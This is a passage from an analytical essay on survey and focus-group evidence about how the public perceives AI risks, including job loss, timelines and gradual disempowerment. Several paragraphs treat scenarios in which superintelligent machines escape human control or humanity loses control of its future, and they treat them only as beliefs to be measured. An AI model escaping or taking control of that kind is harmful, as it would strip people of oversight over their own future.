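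The account is plausible, and it fits the availability heuristic, because people finally had a real example to think of. The example was also more concrete than a chief executive's warning, although Ward and colleagues found only a very small advantage for stories about a single victim. But Engagious changed other things between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could a different set of participants. Engagious doesn't report testing the problems in any other order, so the order may have made no difference.

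After hearing about the incident, people brought up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, though the mention of Hollywood may have prompted them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that a danger resembling a film would seem silly, but these people talked about films while taking the danger more seriously. A real event may make the difference. *The Day After Tomorrow* was not based on one, and British viewers thought extreme climate events less likely after seeing it.

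Participants in the first round supported the proposed laws whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaigner who wants only safety tests and a way to switch off AI in a crisis may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause human extinction.

### Bringing the date forward

Another way to make an undramatic harm feel urgent is to say it will happen soon. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tried this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no date.

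The dates barely changed when people expected jobs to disappear, or how much they supported government retraining for workers and a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn".

The university's account is inconsistent about worry. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later says that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, perhaps because it seemed more credible. If the second, more specific statement is right, urgency backfired or at least didn't help. But with around 600 people in each group, a significant result for one date and not another doesn't prove that the dates had different effects. The safest conclusion is that reading about automation made people a little more worried and the date hardly mattered.

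The experiment changed a number in a short text rather than telling a story, so it can't show that a vivid account of slow decline would fail. Participants also read the text two and a half years before software agents could do a day of skilled work, when the 2026 date may have sounded absurd. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people ignore job losses only because the losses seem far away.

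### Losing a job and losing control

A person can be very worried about unemployment without having considered that it might lead to humanity losing control of the future. To believe in gradual disempowerment, they would also have to think that governments and companies would stop listening to people they no longer needed, and that nobody could reverse this. None of the 2026 polls included a question about that chain of events.

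The closest question is probably one in the ABC News survey about people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. 62% called this a high risk, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. But respondents may have been thinking of a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot, or a driver who is lost without satellite navigation. In the tax office example, citizens can still make their own decisions, but those decisions no longer affect anything. Chapman's question about AI harming the political process is closer on this point, but someone who fears fake videos before an election could also say yes to it.

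*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey by Swedish researchers that asked about jobs and control separately. Of the 1,026 people surveyed between June and October 2024, about 41% thought AI would lead to a major increase in unemployment and 39% thought it would badly damage democracy. While 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, only 28% expected machines that could do every type of job as well as a human. These answers aren't strictly contradictory, because a superintelligence might be unable to do some manual jobs, but the more dramatic idea seems to have been easier to believe than the duller one.

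The survey also gives some idea of how often the two fears go together. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical model to sort people into three groups by their pattern of answers. In the worried group, about 42% of the sample, 70% expected mass unemployment and 65% expected uncontrollable machines. In the optimistic group, about 47% of the sample, the figures were 21% and 11%. The model assumes that the two answers are independent within each group, so the share of people who expected both is roughly:

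0.42 × 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.47 × 0.21 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20

The third group was small and sceptical of nearly everything, so it adds almost nothing to the total. About 20% of Swedes therefore expected both mass unemployment and uncontrollable machines. Half of those who expected mass unemployment also expected uncontrollable machines, compared with just under a quarter of those who didn't. The two fears are clearly related, but many people had only the first. Even those with both may have seen them as separate disasters, since a superintelligence that escapes control is closer to a sudden takeover than to a slow decline.

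Seismic's focus groups came closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Well-educated office workers who used AI heavily and feared for their jobs talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control, but they thought they were losing it to other people. A participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" only "see dollar signs". This version of the story has human villains, who would presumably still be in charge after the jobs have gone. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even the people in charge will eventually lose control.

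A pollster could measure belief in the slow pathway by first asking half the sample about its steps: whether AI will do most paid work, whether governments would then become less attentive to citizens, and whether citizens could ever get their influence back. Both halves would then estimate the chance that people permanently lose control of their future. Support theory suggests that the half asked about the steps would give a higher probability, since few people are likely to think of the steps unaided. Given what happened to the public's estimate of extinction, the pollster should also ask some people for percentages and others for odds.
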